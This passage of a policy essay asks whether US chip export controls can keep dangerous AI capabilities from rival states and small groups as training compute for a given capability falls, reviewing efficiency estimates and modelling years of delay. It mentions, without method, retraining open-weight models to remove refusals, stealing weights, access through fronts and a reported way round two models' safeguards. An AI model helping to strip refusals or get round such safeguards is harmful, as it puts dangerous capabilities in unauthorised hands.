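# Can chip controls keep dangerous AI capabilities out of reach as the computing cost of each capability falls?

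## What are chip controls meant to deny, and to whom?

Chip controls are export rules that ban the sale of certain computer chips and chipmaking machines to certain countries and companies, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to hold back China. The officials behind the rules have said they want to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in AI, and to stop the wrong people from getting AI that could help them make a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. Both aims depend on modern AI models taking an enormous amount of computation to build.

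That arithmetic is called compute and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a program sets the weights by feeding the model huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting them slightly until the output improves. In inference, the finished model computes an answer to someone's question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but there are a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload.

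Leading AI models take so much computation that developers train them on thousands of chips at once. In January 2025 US regulators used 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for the most advanced models. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 7,900 years to reach the threshold. Thirty thousand chips would need a little over three months if they exchanged intermediate results fast enough to work as a single machine, so developers pack them into large data centres with expensive links between them. These clusters are hard to hide, and a few firms dominate several key steps in the chip supply chain. Data, algorithms and finished models, however, can be copied at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute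 on this difference.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the weights, run them on their own hardware and retrain them, including to remove any refusals the developer built in. The developer cannot recall published weights. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes the resulting spread as irreversible.

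The US controls have changed almost every year. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first set on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). These required licences to send China advanced computing chips, goods for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips too. It introduced a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 but never enforced it. Since January 2026, BIS has decided case by case whether to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but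 not the best. In November 2026, it extended licensing to chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

### A lead and a denial

Three weeks before the 2022 rules came out, President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, abandoned the older policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead. In advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). This first aim is relative, since it is met when the best American systems are ahead of the best Chinese ones, whatever either can do. The aim outlived the Biden administration. When BIS (2026) eased the review of H200 sales, it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

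An absolute aim succeeds only if no unauthorised actor has a given capability, however far ahead the leader has moved. BIS's announcement of the January 2025 scheme, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), came close to setting such an aim. It promised to "keep advanced AI models out of the hands of malicious actors", and the dangers it named included chemical and biological weapons and powerful offensive cyber operations.

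Export controls can fully achieve the relative aim and still fail at the absolute one. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model on 10²⁶ operations and finds that it can do X. Export controls hold a rival to a tenth of that compute, so the rival's model can't do X. Later, better training methods cut the compute that X requires by a factor of ten. (Heim and Pilz give a real example of such a fall, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, though cheaper hardware contributed to the drop.) The rival can now train a model that does X on the hardware it already had. The American laboratory has the same better methods and ten times the hardware, so it can build what would have taken 10²⁷ operations at the start, and it has probably found some further capability Y. The rival is as far behind as before, even though it now has X.

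Heim and Pilz distinguish the access effect (a given level of performance gets cheaper for everyone) from the performance effect (a given budget buys more performance for everyone, including the leader). Their model assumes that all actors share equally in the improvements and that nobody's spending changes, but neither assumption holds exactly. A leader that keeps its methods secret, or raises its spending faster than others do, pulls further ahead, and secrecy also delays the rival in reaching X. A leader that publishes its weights hands X to the rival at once, with no training needed. Where a task has a ceiling beyond which improvement hardly matters, the leader's advantage shrinks as others approach it.

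The opposite is also possible, at least in theory. A rival could catch up with the United States and still restrict access to its models. The relative aim would then have failed, but X would remain unavailable to terrorists.

Much of the disagreement over whether chip controls "work" comes from judging them against different aims. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that policymakers should expect controls to slow China's progress but not to stop it. It cites the Cold War export committee of the United States and its allies, which delayed its adversaries' acquisition of technology without preventing it. That record is reasonably good if the aim is to have a lead, but if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, it shows eventual failure and leaves only the length of the delay open to debate.

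### The actors and their routes

An actor who wants X has four ways to get it, and a limit on chip sales bears on them very unequally.

- Train a model that has X. This takes chips, data and skilled people, and it is the route that chip controls obstruct most directly.
- Download an open-weight model that already has X. The actor then needs only enough hardware to run it. The 2025 scheme would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open weights, along with any closed model weaker than the best open one. Under such a rule, a capability slips out of control once somebody publishes a model that has it.
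- Pay for access to someone else's model, openly or through a front. The obstacles are the seller's checks on its customers and the model's own refusals. In 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities and a reported way round their safeguards, as the American Action Forum recounts.
- Steal the weights. A trained model is a set of files, so the main obstacle is the developer's security, though the thief still needs chips to run what he has taken.

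A rival state can try all four. China has a lot of compute to try them with. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of those chips may not have been delivered, and they may vary in performance. Still, if a tenth of that number went into one cluster and matched the H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a month. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. China also has smuggled chips and Huawei's Ascend processors. Chip controls could plausibly widen the gap with a rival that has this much compute,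 but they seem much less likely to keep any one capability from it permanently.

A company under sanctions has less compute and more ways to restructure. The main American instrument is the Entity List, which names firms that exporters may not send controlled goods to without a licence. Because the restriction applies to named firms, part of a business can escape it by being sold. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams and technology with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

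Such a company could also rent computing. The November 2026 rule requires a licence only where a data centre, or a linked group of them, is to provide more than a set volume of computing to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. That volume equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Up to that volume, this rule would not forbid a deal, though other sanctions might. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year, a tenth of the 2025 mark for the most advanced models.

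There seems to be no public estimate of what a criminal or terrorist group could spend on computing, so any number is a guess. If a group spent $100,000 renting H100s at an assumed $3 an hour each, it would get about 33,000 chip-hours, or 5 × 10²² operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about two thousand times as much. Such a group will not train a leading general-purpose model. It will download one, buy access under a false name, or use a stolen one. Chip controls barely affect it directly. The American rules make exceptions for gaming chips, and Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, though they concede that some dangerous uses require little computing and need other remedies.

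Whether the weakest actors get a capability therefore depends on what stronger actors do with their models. If a Chinese laboratory reaches X a year after American laboratories and publishes the weights, the policy has met its relative goal of keeping China behind, but any group with enough hardware to run the model now has X.

### What counts as a hazardous capability

A hazardous cyber capability usually means the ability to find unknown flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and string such steps together into an attack on a real network. All of this happens on computers, so a model with the right tools can do much of the work itself. In biology, by contrast, somebody has to do the physical work in a laboratory, and a general-purpose model contributes advice on planning, design and troubleshooting. The relevant measure there is uplift, meaning how much more a person can accomplish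 with the model than without it.

Heim and Pilz also argue that in cyber, the developer of the strongest model may be able to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, but that in biology the attacker may keep the advantage even against a defender with better AI.

Specialised biological models, such as those that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, may offer another route to dangerous capabilities, and some may need little training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. Developers had to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The imaginary group with $100,000 could buy half the compute needed to reach the lower threshold.

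Determining when a model has become hazardous is harder than scoring it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems where the score is the share the model gets right. Heim and Pilz distinguish a model's performance, which technical measurements capture, from its capabilities, which are the concrete tasks it accomplishes in the world. Capabilities also depend on factors outside the model. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system in 5 per cent of its attempts. That would be a poor benchmark score, but an attacker who can pay for a hundred independent attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting in at least once. Whether the model has the capability therefore depends partly on the attacker's budget for inference and on how well the defenders have patched their systems.

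A biological threshold is harder to define and measure. Each attempt takes weeks and uses up materials, and no responsible tester can carry out the dangerous work in full, so evaluators have to rely on written questions or harmless laboratory tasks that resemble it. The result also depends on the user, since an expert may gain little from a model's advice, while a novice may gain a great deal and still fail. A usable definition of X would have to specify who the user is, what equipment and time they have, and whether they have removed the model's refusals.

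Regulators have mostly resorted to counting operations, which they can at least verify. Sastry and colleagues regard training compute as only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. As methods improve, a model just under a fixed FLOP limit can do more each year, so a threshold that matches the compute a capability needs today will later be too high to catch models with that capability.

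## How fast does the training compute for a fixed capability fall?

Most published estimates put the yearly fall in training compute for a fixed level of AI performance between roughly 1.6-fold and 60-fold. The compute needed for a given capability would take about five years to fall tenfold at the slowest of these rates and less than seven months at the fastest. Much of this spread exists because researchers measured different things.

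The basic method is to pick a performance level, such as a benchmark score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and fit a line through those compute figures on a logarithmic scale. A straight line means that the compute required falls by the same factor every year. If that factor is r, the requirement after t years is the original divided by rᵗ, and it halves every 8.3/ln(r) months. A threefold yearly fall means a halving about every seven and a half months, and a tenfold fall means one about every three and a half.

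In the Chinese Qwen family of models, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out about seven and a half months earlier, and took roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

More data points are hard to get. Each one requires a model's release date, benchmark score and training compute, and developers often keep the compute figure secret. Within a year or two, the best models also score near the maximum on a benchmark, so it no longer separates them well. Many researchers therefore estimate the rate by fitting a statistical model to all the systems they have data for. This uses more data, but the estimate then depends on the equations they chose.

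### From image classifiers to language models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a leading classifier from 2012. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models, according to *Revisiting algorithmic progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019. It had halved every 16 months, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

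Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of image classification performance halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold fall each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time ran from 4 to 25 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between eightfold and 1.4-fold. They also calculated that the pace Hernandez and Brown measured could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target score is easy or hard. An old method can reach an easy score with a little extra compute, so a new method saves little. For a hard score, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute, so the new method appears to save nearly all of it.

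When a hazardous capability first appears, it is equivalent to a hard benchmark score, because only the best model can reach it. Hernandez and Brown caution that the methods of ten years earlier would have needed an astronomical amount of compute to do what the best model now does, if they could have done it at all. A series that starts when the capability arrives leaves out that earlier progress. They suggest that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability appears than afterward. If so, how fast a field reached a capability is a poor guide to how fast that capability will spread.

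For language models, the usual estimate is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, for a total fall of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. This covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason through problems by trial and error.

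Ho has since questioned his own estimate. The statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, but some have better methods than others. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

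### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the worn-out benchmarks by joining 38 of them into one scale. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The fit gives every model a single capability number C, even when two models never sat the same test. They then related C to training compute F:

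C = k · ln F + b

The term k measures how much C rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing their scores isolates the effect of compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the best models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed C fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

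Because k appears in an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated yearly fall, and the estimate of k rests on twelve models. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1-fold to 50-fold. When they followed the models with the most efficient recipes instead of those with the highest scores, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

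*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate. MIRI used compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For thresholds at every five points on the index, it fitted a trend line through the models that set successive records for reaching the threshold with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. After considering other studies, MIRI put the fall at 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

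The trend lines for individual capability levels in the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* deserve more attention than the averages. At 45 points, the estimated fall is 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Elon Musk's company xAI reached that level first with Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of compute, not because anyone invented a tenfold better method in that week. At the levels MIRI could follow for more than two years, compute fell much more slowly, by 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold a year. The 9-fold estimate is probably the most reliable, because it starts with GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, which MIRI thinks was probably the first model to reach that level. At lower levels, an earlier model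 trained with less compute may have got there first, but the data for such models are missing.

A reader commented on the post that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both widely regarded as wasteful, were driving the result. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated catch-up. MIRI had forecast that the least compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year. The reader declined to bet on it but offered another forecast that worked out to about 13-fold, which is quite close to MIRI's given their disagreement over whether the method was reliable at all.

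Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the training compute needed for a fixed capability, including post-training, falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He warned that his guess might be different on another day. One of his cross-checks compares gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with GPT-3, a much older model from the same company. Both took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a test of general knowledge. That improvement implies a twofold to fivefold fall each year.

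| Estimate | Data | Fall per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× (updated) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 joined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Record-setters, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (around its own view of 20×) |
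| Epoch AI | Judgement, all training | 10× | 2–50× |

The six estimates are not all independent of one another. Ho worked on three of them, and MIRI used Epoch AI's compute figures, so an error in those figures could affect several rows.

### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI separates catching up from advancing the frontier. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed to match an earlier model falls in a year. Frontier progress is how much more capable a model the leading developer can train with the same compute as methods improve. Catching up can be easier because the follower knows the capability is possible and may have read how the leader achieved it. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for keeping a capability away from someone.

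Followers can also train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the original model. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, while MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will use whatever models exist to train the next ones. MIRI's choice seems right for an actor who can query or download a strong model, but it overstates how fast the compute requirement falls for an actor who can do neither.

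Benchmarks probably inflate the measured rate. Later developers have had time to train on material that resembles the tests, and some test questions leak into the training data. MIRI's index also includes tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Hardly anyone was training for these in 2023, so older models look worse on them than they did on the tests of their own day. Ho thinks this should make one only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because some of the improvement carries over to other work.

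Post-training can make the fall in compute look smaller or larger than it is. Estimates based on pretraining alone miss the gains from post-training techniques, each of which is often worth five to thirty times the training compute, according to the studies that Ho collects. MIRI's scores include these gains, but its compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for post-training. MIRI believes this was under a tenth of pretraining compute for the great majority of its models, though it acknowledges exceptions such as Grok 4. Reasoning models also do better partly by using more compute each time they answer, which no training figure includes.

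Similar estimates can also describe different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times between six and eight months. One measures training compute, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one comes from the prices of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the price-based rate at 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This suggests that efficiency is improving severalfold a year, but a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

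### Better methods or better data?

If the training compute for a fixed capability fell tenfold each year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. Ho points out that their designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of the gain to better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter these heavily and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well.

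*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by experiment. It took a published model recipe and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared them on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and newest data together cut it by only 1.57-fold a year.

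That rate is far slower than the usual threefold figure, and it is one of the few that come from controlled training runs. It leaves out post-training, model-written data and whatever laboratories keep secret. Patel and Han point out that many innovations in the newer recipes are meant to keep very large training runs stable, and their models were too small to benefit from them. They suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text.

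### Gains that need a large budget

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two kinds. A compute-independent innovation reduces the compute needed by a similar factor at every scale. A compute-dependent one does little for small models, or even harms them, but helps more as training compute grows. The paper measures both by compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs for the same performance.

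Sanderson and colleagues' main compute-dependent example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Earlier designs read a text one piece at a time, while a transformer processes all the pieces at once and so makes better use of many parallel processors. In the translation tests of the 2017 paper that introduced it, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations matched an earlier model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A larger transformer matched another model trained with about fifty times as much compute. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the gain at 20- to 50-fold.

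By contrast, three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold in the team's own experiments. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in his summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. He acknowledges that the test model had only 165 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and that the team classified many of the innovations from the literature without testing them at several scales.

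In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, to measure how the transformer's advantage changes with scale. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to a typical large compute budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, they estimated that switching to early transformers improved compute efficiency roughly 350-fold. A better rule for dividing a budget between a bigger model and more text multiplied that gain by another 3.7. With everything else they counted, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

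This would explain much of the 22,000-fold gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models* without a steady stream of new inventions. Developers would have needed only a couple of very good ideas that became more valuable as training compute grew. The inference is shaky, however. None of the training runs exceeded 10¹⁸ operations, so the curves are extrapolated across at least four orders of magnitude. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a total of 6,930-fold from the study that did these runs, twice the figure in that study's current text. And when *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed the benefit of scale to change over time, it found the effect negligible.

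If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the fall in training compute for X should slow over time. Innovations that depend on scale greatly reduce the compute needed for performance that used to take an enormous training run, but they help much less with performance that took a small one. A newly discovered capability takes an enormous run, so its compute requirement could fall quickly in the first year or two. Once the requirement is modest, further innovations of that sort no longer help much. A forecast that assumes a constant yearly factor would therefore predict that X needs only a small amount of compute sooner than it really will.

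*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which better methods help only the actor with more compute. Suppose capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the available methods. If A rises from 10 to 1,000, an actor with T = 10 stays at a capability of 100, while an actor with T = 1,000 goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000. But the paper also offers another reading of the evidence. Developers may have found methods that suit large amounts of compute because they expected to have it. Someone who expected to have little compute might look for different methods, and could find some.

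The experiments that found slow progress used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed and rental price assumed earlier, 10¹⁹ operations take one H100 about seven hours and cost around $20. The imaginary group with $100,000 could buy 5 × 10²² operations, which is more than the 2023 compute budget for which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 3,360-fold gain. A sanctioned company with 750 rented chips could have 10²⁵ in a year. The slow rates therefore describe a hobbyist with one chip for an afternoon rather than either of these actors. Both may still miss out on methods that only help above 10²⁶ operations, but there are no public experiments at that scale, so we don't know how many such methods exist.

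Lack of access to good methods may be a bigger handicap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while improvements shared by all developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over time. An outsider working from published papers could therefore be years behind the record-setting developers who define the catch-up rate. The study also finds that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier, where anyone trying to match an older capability would be working.

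### Cheaper hardware

Better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model to a fixed capability, while better chips reduce the price of each operation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that compute per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a more recent figure of about 1.3-fold a year.

The two effects multiply, because the cost of training is the number of operations times the price per operation. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $210 million. If the compute requirement falls threefold in a year and the price per operation falls by a factor of 1.3, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9, to about $53 million. If the compute requirement falls tenfold instead, the cost falls by a factor of 13, to $16 million.

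Over several years, better algorithms contribute much more than better hardware. Hardware progress of 1.3-fold a year compounds to 3.7-fold over five years, while algorithmic progress of threefold a year compounds to 243-fold. The two are comparable only at the tiny scales in the experiments.

A chip embargo cuts an actor off from hardware improvements, at least until it finds a smuggler or a foreign data centre, but not from better training methods. An actor with a fixed stock of chips therefore benefits only from the fall in the number of operations needed to train a given capability. If it instead has a fixed sum of money and can find someone willing to rent it computing power, it also benefits from hardware improvements.

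Figures for "effective compute" also include growth in investment, which should be left out of this calculation because extra spending by the leading developers does not reduce the compute that X requires. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies annual gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from growing investment and 3-fold from better methods, and rounds the result down to tenfold a year. That figure describes how fast the leading developers' resources grow, and its resemblance to Ho's tenfold catch-up estimate is a coincidence.

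### Which rates suit a hazardous capability?

These series all track general benchmarks, image classification or text prediction. None tracks the compute needed to find and exploit a software flaw or to help a novice culture a virus, so any rate given for such a task comes from measurements of other tasks.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Tenfold seems the most reasonable central value for an actor who can learn from published methods and other people's models. It is Ho's best guess and is close to the 9-fold rate in the series that starts with GPT-4, the best-grounded of MIRI's long series. Threefold is a sensible slow case for an actor cut off from stronger models and the leading laboratories' unpublished methods, and it allows for some inflation in the benchmarks. Twentyfold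 is a defensible fast case. The 60-fold rate relies on steep trends measured over a few months, so it is better kept for a pessimistic scenario of the first year after X appears.

The training compute needed for cyber capabilities probably falls at a rate in the upper half of this range, because these capabilities draw on programming skill, which developers have strong commercial reasons to improve and can test automatically. Ho and colleagues found that some models do better on a programming benchmark than their general capability predicts, and took this as weak evidence that developers had optimised them for code. The compute needed for biological assistance could fall more slowly, since such assistance depends partly on laboratory knowledge that is scarce in text and hard to check by computer. That is an argument by analogy, and a specialised model trained on biological sequences might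 not follow the language-model trend.

The rates are also more reliable for short projections. MIRI's longest series covers about two and a half years, and the line that starts with GPT-4 covers a fall of roughly 150-fold. Projecting a tenfold annual fall over six years assumes a millionfold drop, far more than any series of matched models has yet covered.

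## How long would a hardware limit keep a fixed capability out of reach?

A hardware limit no longer keeps a capability out of an actor's reach once the compute needed to train it has fallen to what that actor already has. At the rates in the previous section, this would take months for a state-backed firm with a large cluster and several years for a small group with a handful of chips. The estimate for the small group is much less certain, and it holds only if nobody publishes a model with the capability in the meantime.

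### From dollars to performance

The access effect and the performance effect come from a formal model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) adapted from an older argument about training data. The central equation is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the number of dollars an actor spends on training compute. The function f_h converts those dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p, such as a model's accuracy on a set of test images. Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

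As both functions improve, the curve on a graph of performance against spending shifts. The performance effect is the vertical distance between the old curve and the new one, and the access effect is the horizontal distance. Both measure the same shift, so a government can't have the performance effect without the access effect. Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

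Pilz and colleagues then describe how three kinds of actor gain a "Capability X", which a model has once its performance passes some threshold. A large compute investor spends heavily to build the world's best models. A secondary actor, such as a company adding AI to its products, has a substantial budget but isn't trying to lead. A compute-limited actor might be an academic group or a single person. At the start, none of them can afford to train a model with X. As training gets cheaper, the large investor can do so first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the compute-limited one.

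In an invented example, X costs $1 billion to train at the start and the price falls tenfold each year. The large investor always spends $100 million, the secondary actor $10 million and the compute-limited actor $1 million. The large investor gets X after one year, the secondary actor after two and the compute-limited actor after three. After three years, the large investor's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

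The large investor still has ten times the secondary actor's budget, so it is still a year ahead and will stay there as long as both budgets and the rate of decline stay the same. But the price of X keeps falling and must eventually drop below any budget, however small. In the model, therefore, the biggest spender keeps its lead while every fixed capability spreads. In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues cite a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, more than twenty times the figure for GPT-3.

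A lead is worth less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with ten times the budget can improve on them by less than one percentage point. Some ceilings are technical, because a model has extracted everything useful from its training data, though researchers had seen this only in a toy experiment. Others are practical, as with a device that only has to recognise a fixed list of voice commands and doesn't become more useful when its model gets better at rare words.

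At a ceiling, the leader stops improving while the cost of matching it keeps falling, so other actors catch up. The leader can still afford to run more copies of its model, which may help if it uses them for defence. Pilz and colleagues also expect even a slight advantage to bring large gains in direct contests, such as stock trading or a court case. Hacking is arguably somewhat similar, since attackers and defenders search for the same flaws. But a ceiling doesn't change how long X stays out of reach, because that depends on the cost of X and the budget of the actor who wants it, not on the leader's progress.

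### The arithmetic of delay

Pilz and colleagues give no dates, but adding a catch-up rate to their model produces some. Let C be the number of operations that went into the first model with X, and let B be the number that the denied actor can put into one training run. If the required compute falls by a factor r each year, X needs C/rᵗ operations after t years. The actor can train it once that equals B, which gives:

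years of denial = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If the actor's own compute also grows by a factor of g each year, through smuggling, renting or better domestic chips, the gap shrinks by a factor of r × g a year instead of r.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in compute, so long delays require very large cuts. Halving an actor's compute delays it by the time the capability's compute requirement takes to halve. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, that is three and a half months. A one-year delay requires cutting the actor's compute to a tenth of what it was, and a two-year delay requires cutting it to a hundredth.

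If B is already larger than C, the limit does not keep the capability out of reach. This can happen with specialised models. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. Eight H100s could do that many operations in about nine hours.

For a general-purpose model, a reasonable value of C is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. That was the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025. There seem to be no public estimates for the closed models of 2026.

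The state-backed firm in the table below can put 10²⁶ operations into a run, roughly what 90,000 H100s perform in a month. The small group runs a single server of eight H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, which gives about 2.5 × 10²² operations. Renting those chips at the $3 an hour each assumed earlier would cost about $52,000. The sanctioned company from the first section falls between the two, with 750 chips rented for a year. The catch-up rates are the slow case of threefold a year, the sixfold central estimate by Ho and colleagues, the tenfold central value adopted above, and the 16-fold and 60-fold figures from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

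| Denied actor | Compute for one run | 3× a year | 6× | 10× | 16× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed firm | 10²⁶ | 18 months | 11 months | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |
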